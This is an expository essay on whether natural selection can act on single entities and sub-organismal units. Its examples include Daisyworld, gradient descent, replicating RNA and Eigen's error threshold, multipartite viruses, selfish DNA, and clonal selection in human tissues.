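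Ashby worked on a version of this problem in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he measured how hard a machine is to stabilise by the proportion of its possible settings that fail. He showed that a machine with only a few variables active at a time is no harder to stabilise than a small machine that has only those few. Suppose that each of 100 variables has an even chance of settling on any try. Getting all of them to settle together would take about 10^30 tries, but getting ten to settle together would take only about 1,000. Ashby wrote that such a change could turn stabilisation from "impossible" to "possible". The parts that have already settled act as the lock. This works only if the parts are connected loosely enough for one group to keep still while another searches.

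Arthur's example for the biosphere is Daisyworld, an imaginary planet that Lovelock and Andrew Watson described in 1983. Only black and white daisies grow there. Black daisies warm their surroundings by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies cool theirs by reflecting it. When sunlight is too strong, white daisies spread because they keep themselves cool, and this cools the planet. When sunlight is too weak, black daisies spread and warm it. The temperature stays near the daisies' optimum over a wide range of sunlight.

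Arthur treats the planet as the entity and its albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, as the feature. Albedo varies with the random births and deaths of daisies. Under a hot sun, a pale planet stays pale longer than a dark one stays dark. The daisies also breed slowly enough that albedo doesn't change abruptly. So this single planet meets all three conditions.

Daisyworld is a less impressive example than it looks by Arthur's own standard, which calls an adaptation complex if a blind search would take an unreasonable time to find it. Albedo is a single number, so if we divide its range into 100 steps, a blind search should find the best step in about 100 tries. Doolittle has complained that the regulation in Daisyworld is "baked in", to which Arthur and Wilkinson reply by pointing to many later models in which regulation emerges from simple rules for evolving organisms. Bourrat mentions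 versions of the model in which the black daisies also produce white clouds, and the white daisies die out. The lock in Daisyworld is also quite ordinary, since it is a population of daisies in which one colour outbreeds the other.

The same goes for Arthur's account of the sex ratio. Many species have about as many males as females, and he describes an even ratio as a state that a single population tends to stay in. The usual explanation is that when one sex is rare, parents who have more young of that sex get more grandchildren. Arthur accepts both accounts, but the usual one explains why the ratio tends to return to even.

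### Neural networks

Arthur's last example is the training of an artificial neural network, which has no parts that reproduce. Training repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from the required ones. *Gradient descent* calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight a small step in that direction. The size of the step depends on the slope of the loss and on a setting called the learning rate.

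Suppose a network has one weight, and its loss is the square of the weight's distance from 3. If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first three steps take it to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, and it keeps approaching 3. If the learning rate is 1.1, the steps take it to 6.6, −1.3 and 8.2, further from 3 each time. Arthur maps this onto his conditions: the weights vary, values near the best one change less and so last longer, and a low learning rate keeps the variation slow enough for gains to build up.

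Gradient descent fits the first condition badly, because it calculates which way to move each weight so that the change should help, instead of trying random changes that the network then keeps or loses. The steps are still somewhat noisy, since each one usually uses a random selection of the training examples. Arthur himself denies that learning French is cumulative selection, because nobody does it by speaking random gibberish to French people until they reply. Gradient descent seems closer to learning French. The engineers supply the loss function, which defines what counts as a gain.

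Still, a neural network in training becomes complicated and well fitted to a task without rivals or offspring. This shows that a thing can adapt without belonging to a population, but not that natural selection can happen without one. It also gives no reason to expect a lone system to change in ways that help it survive or spread, since training changes a network in whatever way lowers its loss.

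### Selected or transformed

Hermida and Okasha think all single-entity cases lie outside Darwinian explanation. They use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose all the children in a class are unusually good at music. Perhaps each has had intensive training since early childhood, or perhaps the school admits only children who pass a difficult music exam. Training would explain why each child is musical. The exam would explain why the class contains these children instead of others, but it wouldn't make any child more musical.

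Lewontin called explanations that appeal to something like the training *transformational*, and those that appeal to something like the exam *variational*. Lamarck's theory, in which animals change their own organs by using them, was transformational. Darwin's is variational, because it explains the makeup of a population by which variants survived and reproduced.

A population with one member can still have a variational explanation. When only one dodo was left, past selection still explained why the dodo population contained a flightless bird and not one that could fly. For Hermida and Okasha, the problem with sequential selection is that it explains why the Earth has stabilising cycles when this same Earth might have lacked them. The Earth was never selected from among several Earths, so the explanation is transformational, as in the musical training example. At most, the resets result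 in selection among possible states of a single system.

Arthur replies in effect that this is a good sense of "select", since people select the settings on a phone without needing a population of phones. He also thinks biologists can reasonably reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce, and Hermida and Okasha accept that transformational explanations can have scientific value. So they disagree much less about what can happen to a lone system than about what to call it. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, hold that the Earth is an organism but not a *Darwinian individual*, meaning the kind of thing that evolves as a member of a population. They conclude that the objection about populations is misdirected.

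The distinction between selection in a population and change in a lone system matters because predicting them requires different knowledge. If a class admits only players who pass an exam, someone who knows the pass mark can predict how well the class will play without knowing how anyone learned. Similarly, one can predict which members of a population will become common by knowing only which survive and copy themselves best, but to predict how a lone system will change, one has to know the particular mechanism that changes it.

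### Selection or luck

Hermida and Okasha also raise a problem about evidence. If a coin is slightly bent so that it favours heads, and it lands heads on a single flip, we can't tell whether the bend made the difference or it was luck. The same problem arises when a lineage acquires a helpful mutation and then survives. The mutation made survival more likely, but the lineage might have survived without it.

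As a rule of thumb, selection dominates drift in ordinary populations when the effective population size (the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one) multiplied by the fitness advantage is well above 1. Hermida and Okasha's wording compares population size with the advantage, but the product is what matters. With an advantage of 1%, the product is 100 in a population of 10,000, so selection determines the outcome. In a population of ten it is 0.1, and the outcome is mostly chance. For a population of one, even an advantage of 10% gives only 0.1. Hermida and Okasha doubt that the rule extends that far, and they are probably right, because drift is a random change in the shares of different types and a single entity has no shares to change.

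Flipping the coin many times gives more information about whether it is bent. A fair coin lands heads at least 70 times in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 flips, so that result would be good evidence of a bend. Researchers could test sequential selection on one entity in the same way if the entity went through enough resets, or if they could run it again from the start, as they can with a simulation.

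The Earth has had few resets and nobody can rerun it, so Lenton looks for a trend instead. He predicts that a planet with memory should have fewer upheavals of its own making as it ages. Over roughly the last 540 million years, species have become more diverse and the background rate of extinction has fallen, as he predicts, but that period covers only about 13% of the history of life. Ice covered most or all of the planet between about 720 and 635 million years ago, after life had already had more than three billion years to make conditions more stable. It's unclear whether life or something else set off the freeze. The record is consistent with Lenton's theory but gives it little support, and he says it is hard to tell whether stability has increased.

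### The same change at two levels

The Price equation shows where the two sides disagree. Its selection term depends on the variance of a trait, which is zero when there is only one entity. Bourrat points out that any change in a lone entity therefore counts as transmission. The name is misleadingly narrow, because the transmission term covers everything apart from selection, as Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. But a change that counts as transmission for the whole entity may be due to selection among its parts.

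Suppose a single entity consists of 60 parts of type A and 40 of type B. Each A part leaves an average of 1.2 exact copies, and each B part leaves an average of 1.0. The entity then has 72 A parts and 40 B parts, so the share of A has risen by 0.043, from 0.600 to 0.643.

If we treat the whole as the only member of its population, its trait is its share of A. A trait can't vary in a population of one, so the covariance is zero and the entire change of 0.043 counts as transmission. If we treat the parts as the population, the trait is 1 for an A part and 0 for a B part. Mean fitness is 1.12, and the covariance is 0.72 − 1.12 × 0.6 = 0.048. Dividing the covariance by mean fitness gives the same change of 0.043, but now all of it counts as selection, because the parts are copied exactly and transmission contributes nothing.

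Bourrat gives the example of a planet that brightens from black to white in four equal steps. All four steps are transmission if the planet is treated as a single entity, but among its individual organisms, two steps are selection and the other two are some organisms changing colour. Bourrat regards both descriptions as correct and the choice between them as a matter of convenience.

Describing the parts does give more information, however. If four B parts had turned into A parts and nothing had copied itself, the share of A would have risen by 0.04 with no selection at either level. At the level of the whole, that case looks almost the same as the first one. Bourrat accepts that the Earth could change with no selection at any level. He also points out that selection in one ecosystem can cancel out selection in another, leaving the whole unchanged despite plenty of selection at lower levels.

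The calculation doesn't determine whether having more A parts is good for the whole. This brings back Dawkins's worry about organisms that take the benefits without contributing. Bourrat replies that a varied planet consists of many patches. If free riders ruin one patch, they die out with it, and organisms from healthier patches move in. He finds the worry harder to answer when damage spreads everywhere before it harms those who cause it.

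Simulations give some support to both sides. Lenton describes the Flask model, in which simulated microbes take up some nutrients, excrete others and alter conditions such as temperature as a by-product. In a single well-mixed flask, the microbes come to recycle nutrients efficiently, because those that can use whatever is plentiful do best. But a mutant that exploits a neglected resource occasionally changes the conditions so fast that everything dies. When several flasks exchange microbes, communities that improve their surroundings become denser and spread into other flasks at the expense of communities that degrade theirs. The microbes regulate their environment best when the flasks mix at intermediate rates, which keep the flasks different from each other. Selection among the parts can therefore stabilise or destroy the whole, depending partly on how the parts are connected.

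Lenton concludes that a single system can grow more stable if it consists of diverse things that keep their properties over time and have some source of new variation. He adds that Price and Lewontin would probably not have called this natural selection, but that the label doesn't concern him. Hermida and Okasha also accept that selection acts among organisms inside the biosphere, but deny that this makes the biosphere itself a product of selection. The answer therefore depends largely on what the single entity contains. If its parts vary and copy themselves at different rates, ordinary natural selection is going on inside it, even if the whole has no rivals. If they don't, the entity can still change and even adapt, but only if something inside it or someone outside it acts as the lock.

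## Replicating molecules and viruses

The smallest things known to undergo natural selection are single molecules. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is made of RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit called nucleotides. They put this RNA in a test tube with free nucleotides and Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it, but no bacteria. After 20 minutes they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a fresh tube, and they made 74 transfers in all. Over the course of the experiment they cut the time in each tube from 20 minutes to five, which gave fast-copying RNA a growing advantage.

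After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could make infectious virus. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It built up 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was only about a sixth of the original size, that meant 15 times as many new molecules in the same time. The final molecule weighed about 170,000 daltons, which is roughly 500 nucleotides. (*Viruses and Evolution* puts it at 218 nucleotides, down from 4,217, but 218 doesn't fit the weight measured in 1967.)

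The experiment met all of Lewontin's conditions. The molecules varied because copying sometimes dropped a stretch of RNA or put in a wrong letter. Copies inherited these changes because the enzyme builds each new strand by matching letters to an existing one. Shorter molecules took less time to copy, so they left more copies. The main limits were time and, once a tube held more RNA than the enzyme could copy at once, the amount of enzyme. Nucleotides were less scarce because every tube held a fresh stock. Survival without copying hardly mattered, because each transfer left about 92% of the RNA behind. Of the roughly 90 billion molecules in the first tube, only about one should have been left after ten transfers.

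The RNA had no goals. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the supplied enzyme copied the RNA. A replicator can therefore evolve even if something else copies it.

The RNA shrank in stages, and each new size arose from the RNA that had done well before it, so selection was not just sorting out short molecules already present in the first tube. Selection could also produce changes other than shortening. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a dye that interferes with copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three new single-letter mutations and resisted the dye better.

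### Eigen's error threshold

Copying errors supply the variation that selection needs, but they also spoil good sequences. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much error a sequence can tolerate.

Suppose one sequence, the *master*, leaves s copies in each round for every copy that any other sequence leaves. Each letter has a probability u of being copied wrongly, so a sequence of L letters has a probability Q = (1 − u)^L of being copied without error. For simplicity, assume that mutants never mutate back into the master, since such mutations are unlikely in a long sequence.

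When the master is rare, the rest of the population leaves about one copy each. The master leaves s copies, of which s × Q are correct. So its share grows only if

s × Q > 1

When u is small, (1 − u)^L is close to e^(−uL). Putting this into the condition and taking logarithms gives a limit on length:

L < ln(s) / u

If the master copies itself ten times as fast as the rest (s = 10) and one letter in 100 is miscopied, the limit on its length is 2.3/0.01, or about 230 letters. A master of 200 letters has a 13.4% chance of an error-free copy (Q = 0.134), so s × Q is 1.34 and selection can keep it. As it spreads, the population's average output, 1 + (s − 1) × share, rises. The master's share stops growing when that average reaches s × Q, at a share of only 3.8%. A master of 250 letters still copies itself ten times as fast as the rest, but s × Q is 0.81, so when it is rare its share falls by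 about 19% a round until it disappears.

In terms of the Price equation, selection still favours a master that is too long, but the transmission part outweighs it. The length limit depends much less on the advantage s than on the error rate. Doubling s to 20 raises the limit only from 230 letters to about 300, while halving the error rate doubles it to 460. More accurate copying makes new variants rarer but helps selection keep any that do better, so it doesn't protect a population from selection unless it removes variation altogether.

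The formula assumes that every mutant is equally bad. In practice, many mutations do little harm, so a population can lose its best sequence and still keep many that work. Eigen called the resulting cloud of related mutants a *quasispecies*.

### RNA that copies RNA

The threshold is a problem for theories in which life began with RNA. Accurate copying seems to need a large, complicated molecule, but a population can't keep a large molecule until copying is accurate.

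One solution is to find a smaller RNA that can copy RNA. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that started with about 12 trillion random RNA sequences and selected those that could join pieces of RNA along a template. After 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, the search produced QT45, an RNA of 45 nucleotides that can copy other RNA without protein. Earlier RNAs with this ability had about 150 to 300 nucleotides. QT45 works in slightly alkaline ice and builds its copies from ready-made blocks of three nucleotides.

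Copying an RNA takes two steps, because the first copy is a complementary strand, and only a copy of that strand restores the original. QT45 can do both steps, but so far only in separate reactions. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% after 72 days, and the second needed one ready-made block of six nucleotides. QT45 has to fold up to copy RNA and unfold to be copied. It also tends to stick to its complementary strand, which makes both strands useless.

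QT45 can't yet evolve by itself. In the team's standard reaction mix, it has a half-life of about 117 days, so about a third of it would break down in the time it takes to make those few copies. Accuracy is also a problem, because QT45 gets only 94.1% of letters right when it makes its complementary strand. At that accuracy, even with an advantage of ten, Eigen's formula allows only about 39 letters, slightly too few for QT45. Gianni and colleagues made a better estimate from the measured activity of thousands of QT45 mutants. By their estimate, working versions would make up less than 0.5% of the population at QT45's present accuracy, but about 12% if it got 97.4% of letters right, as a larger and unrelated RNA copier does. Szokoli and Hingey (2026) note that no RNA of this kind can yet copy itself from single nucleotides.

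### Hosts and parasites

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Tokyo got around these problems by using an RNA that carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase. They supply the cell machinery that turns the gene into the enzyme, which then copies the RNA. Unlike Spiegelman's RNA, this one can lose a gene it needs if it gets shorter.

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, began with a single RNA sequence in tiny water droplets in oil. In each of 240 rounds, they kept the droplets at 37 °C for five hours, diluted them five-fold with fresh droplets, and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split.

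Parasites soon appeared. Copying errors occasionally deleted much of the replicase gene but left the two ends of the RNA, where the replicase binds. These shortened RNAs make no replicase, but replicases made by other RNAs copy them, and do so quickly because they are short. The full-length RNAs had about 2,000 nucleotides, and the parasites that came to dominate had about 500. An RNA that makes replicase has no preferential access to it, so any RNA that keeps the ends and loses the gene has an advantage as long as there are still hosts to make the replicase.

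In one well-mixed tube, the parasites would probably multiply until there were too few hosts to make the enzyme, and then copying would stop. Droplets prevent this by keeping some hosts away from the parasites. If droplets contain an average of one parasite each, distributed at random, about 37% of them contain none, and hosts in those droplets can multiply freely. A parasite alone in a droplet leaves no copies. When parasites become common, they therefore ruin many of the droplets they are in, and when they become rare, the hosts recover. Hosts can also survive parasites without droplets if molecules mostly stay near their neighbours. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* describes a model in which communities of RNA on a surface resist parasites.

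The hosts also evolved. For most of the experiment, different lineages rose and fell sharply in number, but over roughly the last 50 rounds three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted. One host's enzyme copied all five. One parasite could use only that host's enzyme, while the other could use the enzymes of all three hosts, though less efficiently. The two most important hosts were each fairly resistant to a different parasite. Two more runs, branched from the first at around round 75, also ended with several coexisting hosts and parasites, though with different mutations.

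Mizuuchi and colleagues then mixed one representative of each lineage and started again. One host soon disappeared, possibly because it depended on an RNA they hadn't isolated, but the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. In simulations, removing any one of the four usually drove another extinct. Without the parasite that used all the enzymes, for example, one host outcompeted the other, and the parasite that depended on the losing host died out too. So a parasite can help a host survive by holding back its rival. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports a similar result from a broader set of simulations, in which two hosts and a parasite could coexist under a wider range of conditions than three hosts, or one host and two parasites.

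Mizuuchi and colleagues describe the host that copies everything as cooperative. That fairly describes its effects, but they didn't show that it lasted because it copied the others. Its enzyme's ability to copy them may just be a by-product of how it copies itself.

It is harder to say what selection acts on here than in Spiegelman's tubes. Each RNA is a replicator, but how many copies it leaves depends on the other RNAs in its droplet. Droplets with more hosts and fewer parasites produce more RNA, and without these differences between droplets the hosts would probably not survive. But the droplets don't last or have offspring, because the next stirring mixes their contents together.

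### What is selected in a virus

Qβ shows that the interactor can change even when the genome stays the same. In a bacterium, a Qβ genome spreads only if it can complete a whole cycle of infection, which includes making a protein coat to carry it to the next cell. In Spiegelman's tubes it only had to be a good template for copying, so the genes for everything else were useless and slowed it down. The RNA is the replicator in both cases. In the tube, the interactor is just the RNA molecule, but in nature it includes at least the coat around the genome, and perhaps more.

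Many viruses with RNA genomes make so many copying errors that an infection soon contains a cloud of mutants, called a quasispecies. Eigen argued, with some reason, that selection acts on the whole quasispecies. In the earlier example, the master sequence of 200 letters copies itself ten times as fast as its mutants, but most of its copies are faulty, so its lineage grows in the long run by a factor of only 1.34 per round. A second sequence that copies itself just twice as fast as those mutants, but whose own mutants are all as good as it is, grows by a factor of 2, so its lineage wins despite copying more slowly.

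However, following each sequence for several rounds and counting its descendants gives the same answer without treating the cloud as a unit. The cloud is a useful summary of those descendants, but it is more than a summary if the mutants affect each other's success, as they can when several infect the same cell.

Defective virus particles are the clearest case. Like the parasites in the droplets, they have lost essential genes but kept the parts of the genome needed for copying and packing. A defective particle that enters a cell alone cannot reproduce. If a complete virus of the same kind enters too, its proteins copy and pack both genomes, and the defective genome often outcompetes the complete one because it is shorter.

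This way of spreading works better in crowded infections, where many particles enter each cell. Suppose half of all particles are defective and particles enter cells at random. With an average of five particles per cell, a defective particle shares its cell with at least one complete virus about 92% of the time. With an average of one particle for every ten cells, it does so only about 5% of the time. Defective particles therefore increase in crowded infections until complete viruses become scarce, and then they decline.

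The infected cell is a better candidate for the unit of selection than the particle, because genomes share proteins within a cell, and the same defective particle can be very successful or completely sterile depending on which other genomes share its cell. But cells don't pass on their mix of viruses intact unless the particles travel together. Some viruses leave cells in clumps or in shared membrane sacs, so a whole group infects the next cell. Complete and defective genomes can then stay together, and groups with too many defective members tend to produce fewer new particles. Selection among groups can restrain the defective genomes only if some groups carry more of them than others and produce fewer particles as a result.

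### Eight segments in different cells

A multipartite virus has a genome split into several segments, each packed in a separate particle, so no particle is complete. Faba bean necrotic stunt virus, which infects bean plants, has eight segments, each about 1,000 letters long. One encodes the protein that starts the copying of all eight, another encodes the coat, and a third encodes a protein that moves the virus around the plant.

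Virologists had assumed that all eight segments must enter the same cell, which would make infection very difficult. If each segment had an independent 50% chance of reaching a given cell, all eight would arrive in only one cell in 256. For a cell to have a 50% chance of receiving all eight, each segment would need about a 92% chance of reaching it.

Sicard, Pirolles and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption in *A multicellular way of life for a multipartite virus* by labelling pairs of segments with red and green fluorescent probes. The two segments of a pair were usually in different cells. Because the researchers might have missed faint signals, they also measured how much of each colour every infected cell contained. When both probes targeted the same segment, the amounts of red and green had correlations of at least 0.9. When one probe targeted the copying segment and the other the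 coat segment, the researchers found no significant positive correlation in any of ten plants.

The coat segment can't start its own copying, so it needs a protein made from the copying segment. Only about 40% of cells with the coat segment also had detectable amounts of the copying segment, but nearly 85% had the protein. Sicard and colleagues concluded that either the protein or the RNA message for making it moves between cells. They think the protein had been present in the other 15% too and had since broken down. They didn't observe the movement directly, and they traced only this one function, but the result is hard to explain otherwise.

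The segments may not have to travel to a new plant together. Michalakis and Blanc (2024), in *Aspects of the lifestyle of multipartite viruses*, list separate transmission among the surprising features of this virus and ask how many other viruses share it. Sicard and colleagues report that multipartite viruses make up 35–40% or more of the known genera and families of viruses that infect plants and fungi.

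Each segment is a replicator, and different versions of the coat segment can compete to be the one that spreads. The coat segment and the copying segment are partners, because a plant that contained only coat segments would soon have no protein to copy them. The same distinction between rivals and partners makes nutrient cycles hard to count, but here one can make it by reading the sequences. The interactor is harder to identify. It seems to be the infection of a whole piece of plant tissue, which has no membrane or definite edge. It can't be the particle, which carries an eighth of the genome, or the cell, which often lacks most of the segments. Sharing proteins this widely should leave the virus open to parasites, since a segment with a broken gene could be copied and packed using proteins from its neighbours.

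### A cell with little beyond its copying machinery

Viruses depend on cells partly because they have no ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. In 2025 a team led by Takuro Nakayama at the University of Tsukuba described *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, a cellular organism close to the border between cells and viruses. They were sequencing the DNA associated with a single cell of marine plankton when they found an unexpected circular genome of 238,000 base pairs. The organism belongs to the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, and its genome is less than half the size of the smallest archaeal genome then known. The team suspected a software error, but different sequencing methods and programs all gave the same circle.

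*Sukunaarchaeum* has only 189 protein-coding genes, according to Europa Press' *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes* (2026). More than half of its genome is for copying its DNA and making proteins, as Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) explains, and the genes for processing nutrients seem to be missing. Another quarter codes for large proteins that probably sit in its membrane and help it interact with a host. Some viruses have much bigger genomes, but unlike viruses, *Sukunaarchaeum* has its own ribosomes. Cockerill (2026), in *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record*, notes that the version of the paper published in October 2026 no longer compares it to a virus.

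Nobody has watched *Sukunaarchaeum* evolve, so the evidence for selection is in the genes it still has. Chance can explain why a parasite loses genes it doesn't need, but it poorly explains the loss of nearly everything except the copying machinery. Quanta Magazine contrasts it with *Carsonella ruddii*, a bacterium that lives inside sap-feeding insects and has an even smaller genome of about 159,000 base pairs. *Carsonella* has kept genes that make nutrients for the insect and lost much of its ability to reproduce by itself. The genes each has kept are a clue to which unit selection has been acting on, because they make sense if *Carsonella* lineages last by keeping their insects alive and *Sukunaarchaeum* lineages last by copying themselves with resources taken from a host.

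The clue is not conclusive, because some of the unidentified genes might process nutrients. Biologists know *Sukunaarchaeum* only from its DNA. They haven't seen the cell, don't know its host, and can't say whether it lives inside that host or on its surface. As with the RNAs in droplets and the scattered bean virus, it is easier to tell that selection has acted than to define the boundaries of what it acts on.

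## Selection among the parts of one organism

An animal has a clearer boundary than a virus scattered through a bean plant, and nearly all its cells descend from one fertilised egg. Even so, some of its genes leave more copies than others, and so do some of its cells. One mammal therefore contains several populations under selection, which affect it in different ways.

| Population | What varies | What multiplies | Timescale | Effect on the organism |
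|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile DNA | Sequence and position of each element | Stretches of DNA | Many generations | Mostly slight harm, occasionally a benefit |
| Rival chromosomes in sperm | Ability to disable sperm without the chromosome | Chromosomes | One generation per contest | Harm |
| Cells in healthy tissue | Mutations | Cells | Decades | Often none, sometimes a step towards cancer |
| Stem cells that make sperm | Mutations | Cells | Decades | Harm to children |
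| Tumour cells | Mutations | Cells | Years to decades | Harm, often fatal |
| Transmissible cancers | Mutations | Cells | Decades or longer | Harm to every host |
| Antibody-making cells | Antibody genes | Cells | Weeks | Benefit |

### DNA that spreads at its carrier's expense

In 1980 *Nature* published back-to-back papers by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and by W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza on DNA that spreads without helping the organism. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) credit the two papers with introducing "selfish DNA" to biologists at large. DNA is called selfish when it increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers.

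Transposable elements, the most abundant kind, are stretches of DNA that can move, or insert copies of themselves, elsewhere in the genome. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, note that these elements form the largest part of many genomes and that a few now perform essential functions in the organism. In humans, two families, LINEs and SINEs, make up a third of the genome, according to *Coexistence vs collapse in transposon populations*. LINEs carry genes for their own copying enzymes, while SINEs lack such genes and rely on the LINEs' enzymes, much as the shortened RNAs in Ichihashi's droplets relied on their hosts. Active SINEs outnumber active LINEs by at least ten to one.

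An insertion can kill the organism by breaking a vital gene, but *The struggle for life of the genome's selfish architects* points out that most insertions land in dispensable DNA, often inside other elements, and do little. *Birth, School, Work, Death, and Resurrection* explains why even harmful elements persist. In a species that reproduces by dividing, an element normally reaches only its carrier's descendants, which leave fewer offspring than non-carriers if it harms them. In a sexual species, eggs and sperm combine DNA from two lineages, so the element can copy itself into chromosomes that lacked it.

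A short calculation gives the limit on the harm. In a population of steady size, each animal leaves two surviving young on average. An ordinary gene that the animal carries in one copy goes to half of them, so one copy leaves one copy. Suppose an element would leave R copies if it did no harm, but each copy reduces its carrier's surviving young by a fraction s. While the element is rare, it spreads if

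R × (1 − s) > 1, which means s < 1 − 1/R

If an element inserts one new copy every hundred generations, R is 1.01, and the element breaks even if it reduces its carriers' number of young by about 1%. An element that inserted a copy every generation could spread even while halving that number, but not for long, because copies would accumulate in each animal and do more harm.

### The mouse t haplotype

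*Meiotic drive* raises R without extra copying. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and it normally gives each chromosome of a pair an equal chance of reaching an offspring. House mice carry a version of chromosome 17, the t haplotype, that breaks this rule in males. A male with one t makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. But genes on the t chromosome act as a poison that impairs the tails of sperm lacking t, while sperm with t carry an antidote. Inverted stretches of the chromosome keep the genes for the poison and the antidote together.

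*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when males with one copy of the t haplotype mated with normal females, 89.7% of 175 young inherited it. When the mother was the carrier, 51.8% of 203 young did, which doesn't differ significantly from half. Carriers are equally likely to be male or female, so R is 0.897 + 0.5, or about 1.4. The haplotype could therefore spread from rarity even if carriers of both sexes left 28% fewer young, or if male carriers alone left 44% fewer.

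The harm done by t increases as it becomes common. Most versions kill embryos that inherit two copies, and others leave males with two copies sterile. If mating were random, two copies were always lethal and t had no other disadvantage, the share of adults carrying t would settle at 1 − √(1/k − 1), where k is the rate at which males pass on t. For k = 0.897, that is 66%. Presgraves and colleagues give the actual share as between zero and about 30%, so t must have other disadvantages.

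Sperm competition is probably one of them. In a male carrier, t disables about half of the sperm, and the antidote only partly protects the rest. According to *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*, he fathers very few young when the female also mates with a normal male. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links the decline of t in a wild population to females mating with several males. Even so, t has lasted for roughly two or three million years, harming mice throughout.

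### Clones in healthy tissue

Dividing cells also form a population. A blood stem cell gains about 17 mutations a year, most of which have no effect on it. A *driver* mutation makes a cell leave more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants form a growing *clone*.

Researchers detect selection among an organism's cells by comparing mutations that change a gene's protein with mutations that change only its DNA sequence, which should build up by chance alone. If a gene has three times as many protein-changing mutations as chance predicts, selection probably accounts for about two-thirds of them. If it has fewer than chance predicts, cells with those mutations have tended to disappear.

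Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, applied this method to cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers sent by post. They found 46 genes in which selection favoured mutations, and about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10–20% of the cells carried a driver, though nearly all the clones were tiny. Selection also removed some cells. Mutations that cut short the proteins of essential genes were 31% rarer than expected by chance.

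The mutations that best help cells spread are not always the most dangerous to the body. Lawson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of cheek cells in people aged 65 to 85 carry a driver mutation in the gene NOTCH1, and 3% carry one in TP53. In head and neck cancers, the figures are 16% for NOTCH1 and 69% for TP53. So NOTCH1 clones spread well but seem about as likely to turn cancerous as ordinary cells, while the less common TP53 clones are much more dangerous.

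The shape of a tissue affects how much selection can do. MeteoWeb's *Studio scientifico scopre come l'evoluzione darwiniana guida lo sviluppo del cancro* (2026) describes a review in *Nature* by Nuria Lopez-Bigas, Allan Balmain and others that compares the gullet with the colon. Stem cells in the lining of the gullet have no barriers between them, so a favoured clone can keep expanding. The colon's stem cells sit in small pits called crypts, where drift matters more. In a crypt with seven stem cells, a new mutation with no effect has a one in seven (14%) chance of taking over. By a standard formula for drift and selection, a mutation with a 10% advantage has only about a 19% chance, and even if it takes over, the crypt wall blocks it from spreading further.

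Conditions in the tissue also affect which mutant cells spread. The review argues that most known or suspected causes of cancer in humans don't cause mutations. Alcohol, obesity, air pollution and very hot drinks mainly favour mutant cells that already exist, for example through inflammation. Similarly, *Cancer treatment alters mutant selection in normal esophagus* found that patients in different cancer treatment groups had similar densities of mutations in the gullet, but that selection had favoured different mutations in each group. Most of the mutations probably predated the treatment.

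### Fifty years of growth in the blood

*Clonal dynamics of haematopoiesis across the human lifespan* (Mitchell, Spencer Chapman and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed the family trees of blood cells from ten people, using the whole genomes of 3,579 colonies, each grown from a single cell. In adults under 65, 20,000 to 200,000 stem cells contributed fairly evenly to the blood, and each clone made up less than 2% of it. In people over 75, 12 to 18 clones together made up 30–60%. Most of these clones had started growing before the person was 40. Only 22% had a known driver mutation, so researchers have probably identified only a minority of the mutations that help blood stem cells multiply.

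The loss of diversity in old age looks abrupt because clones grow exponentially. Suppose one of 100,000 stem cells acquires a driver mutation when a person is 20, and its clone grows by 20% a year. The clone would take 38 years to reach 1% of all the stem cells, but only about 13 more to reach 10%. In simulations by Mitchell and colleagues, a constant supply of driver mutations and a constant number of stem cells were enough to reproduce the sudden loss.

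The growth rate in this example is realistic. *Evolutionary dynamics in the years preceding acute myeloid leukaemia* (Watson, Poon and colleagues, 2026) is based on blood samples taken from 47 women in the years before they were diagnosed with this cancer. According to its model, two-thirds of the women had acquired the first driver by age 20, and the early clones grew by 10–30% a year. Some cells in these clones then gained further drivers with advantages up to 100 times as large, and their descendants could take over the whole blood system decades before diagnosis. This is cumulative selection, and as with the bacteria in the antibiotic experiment, the early growth makes the next useful mutation more likely.

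### Sperm and the next generation

Mutations in the stem cells that make sperm can pass to children, unlike those in blood clones, which die with the body. In *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found 40 genes in which selection among these stem cells favours mutations. Most of the genes are linked to developmental disorders or inherited cancer risk. A mutation that makes a stem cell multiply in the testis can disrupt growth when every cell of an embryo carries it.

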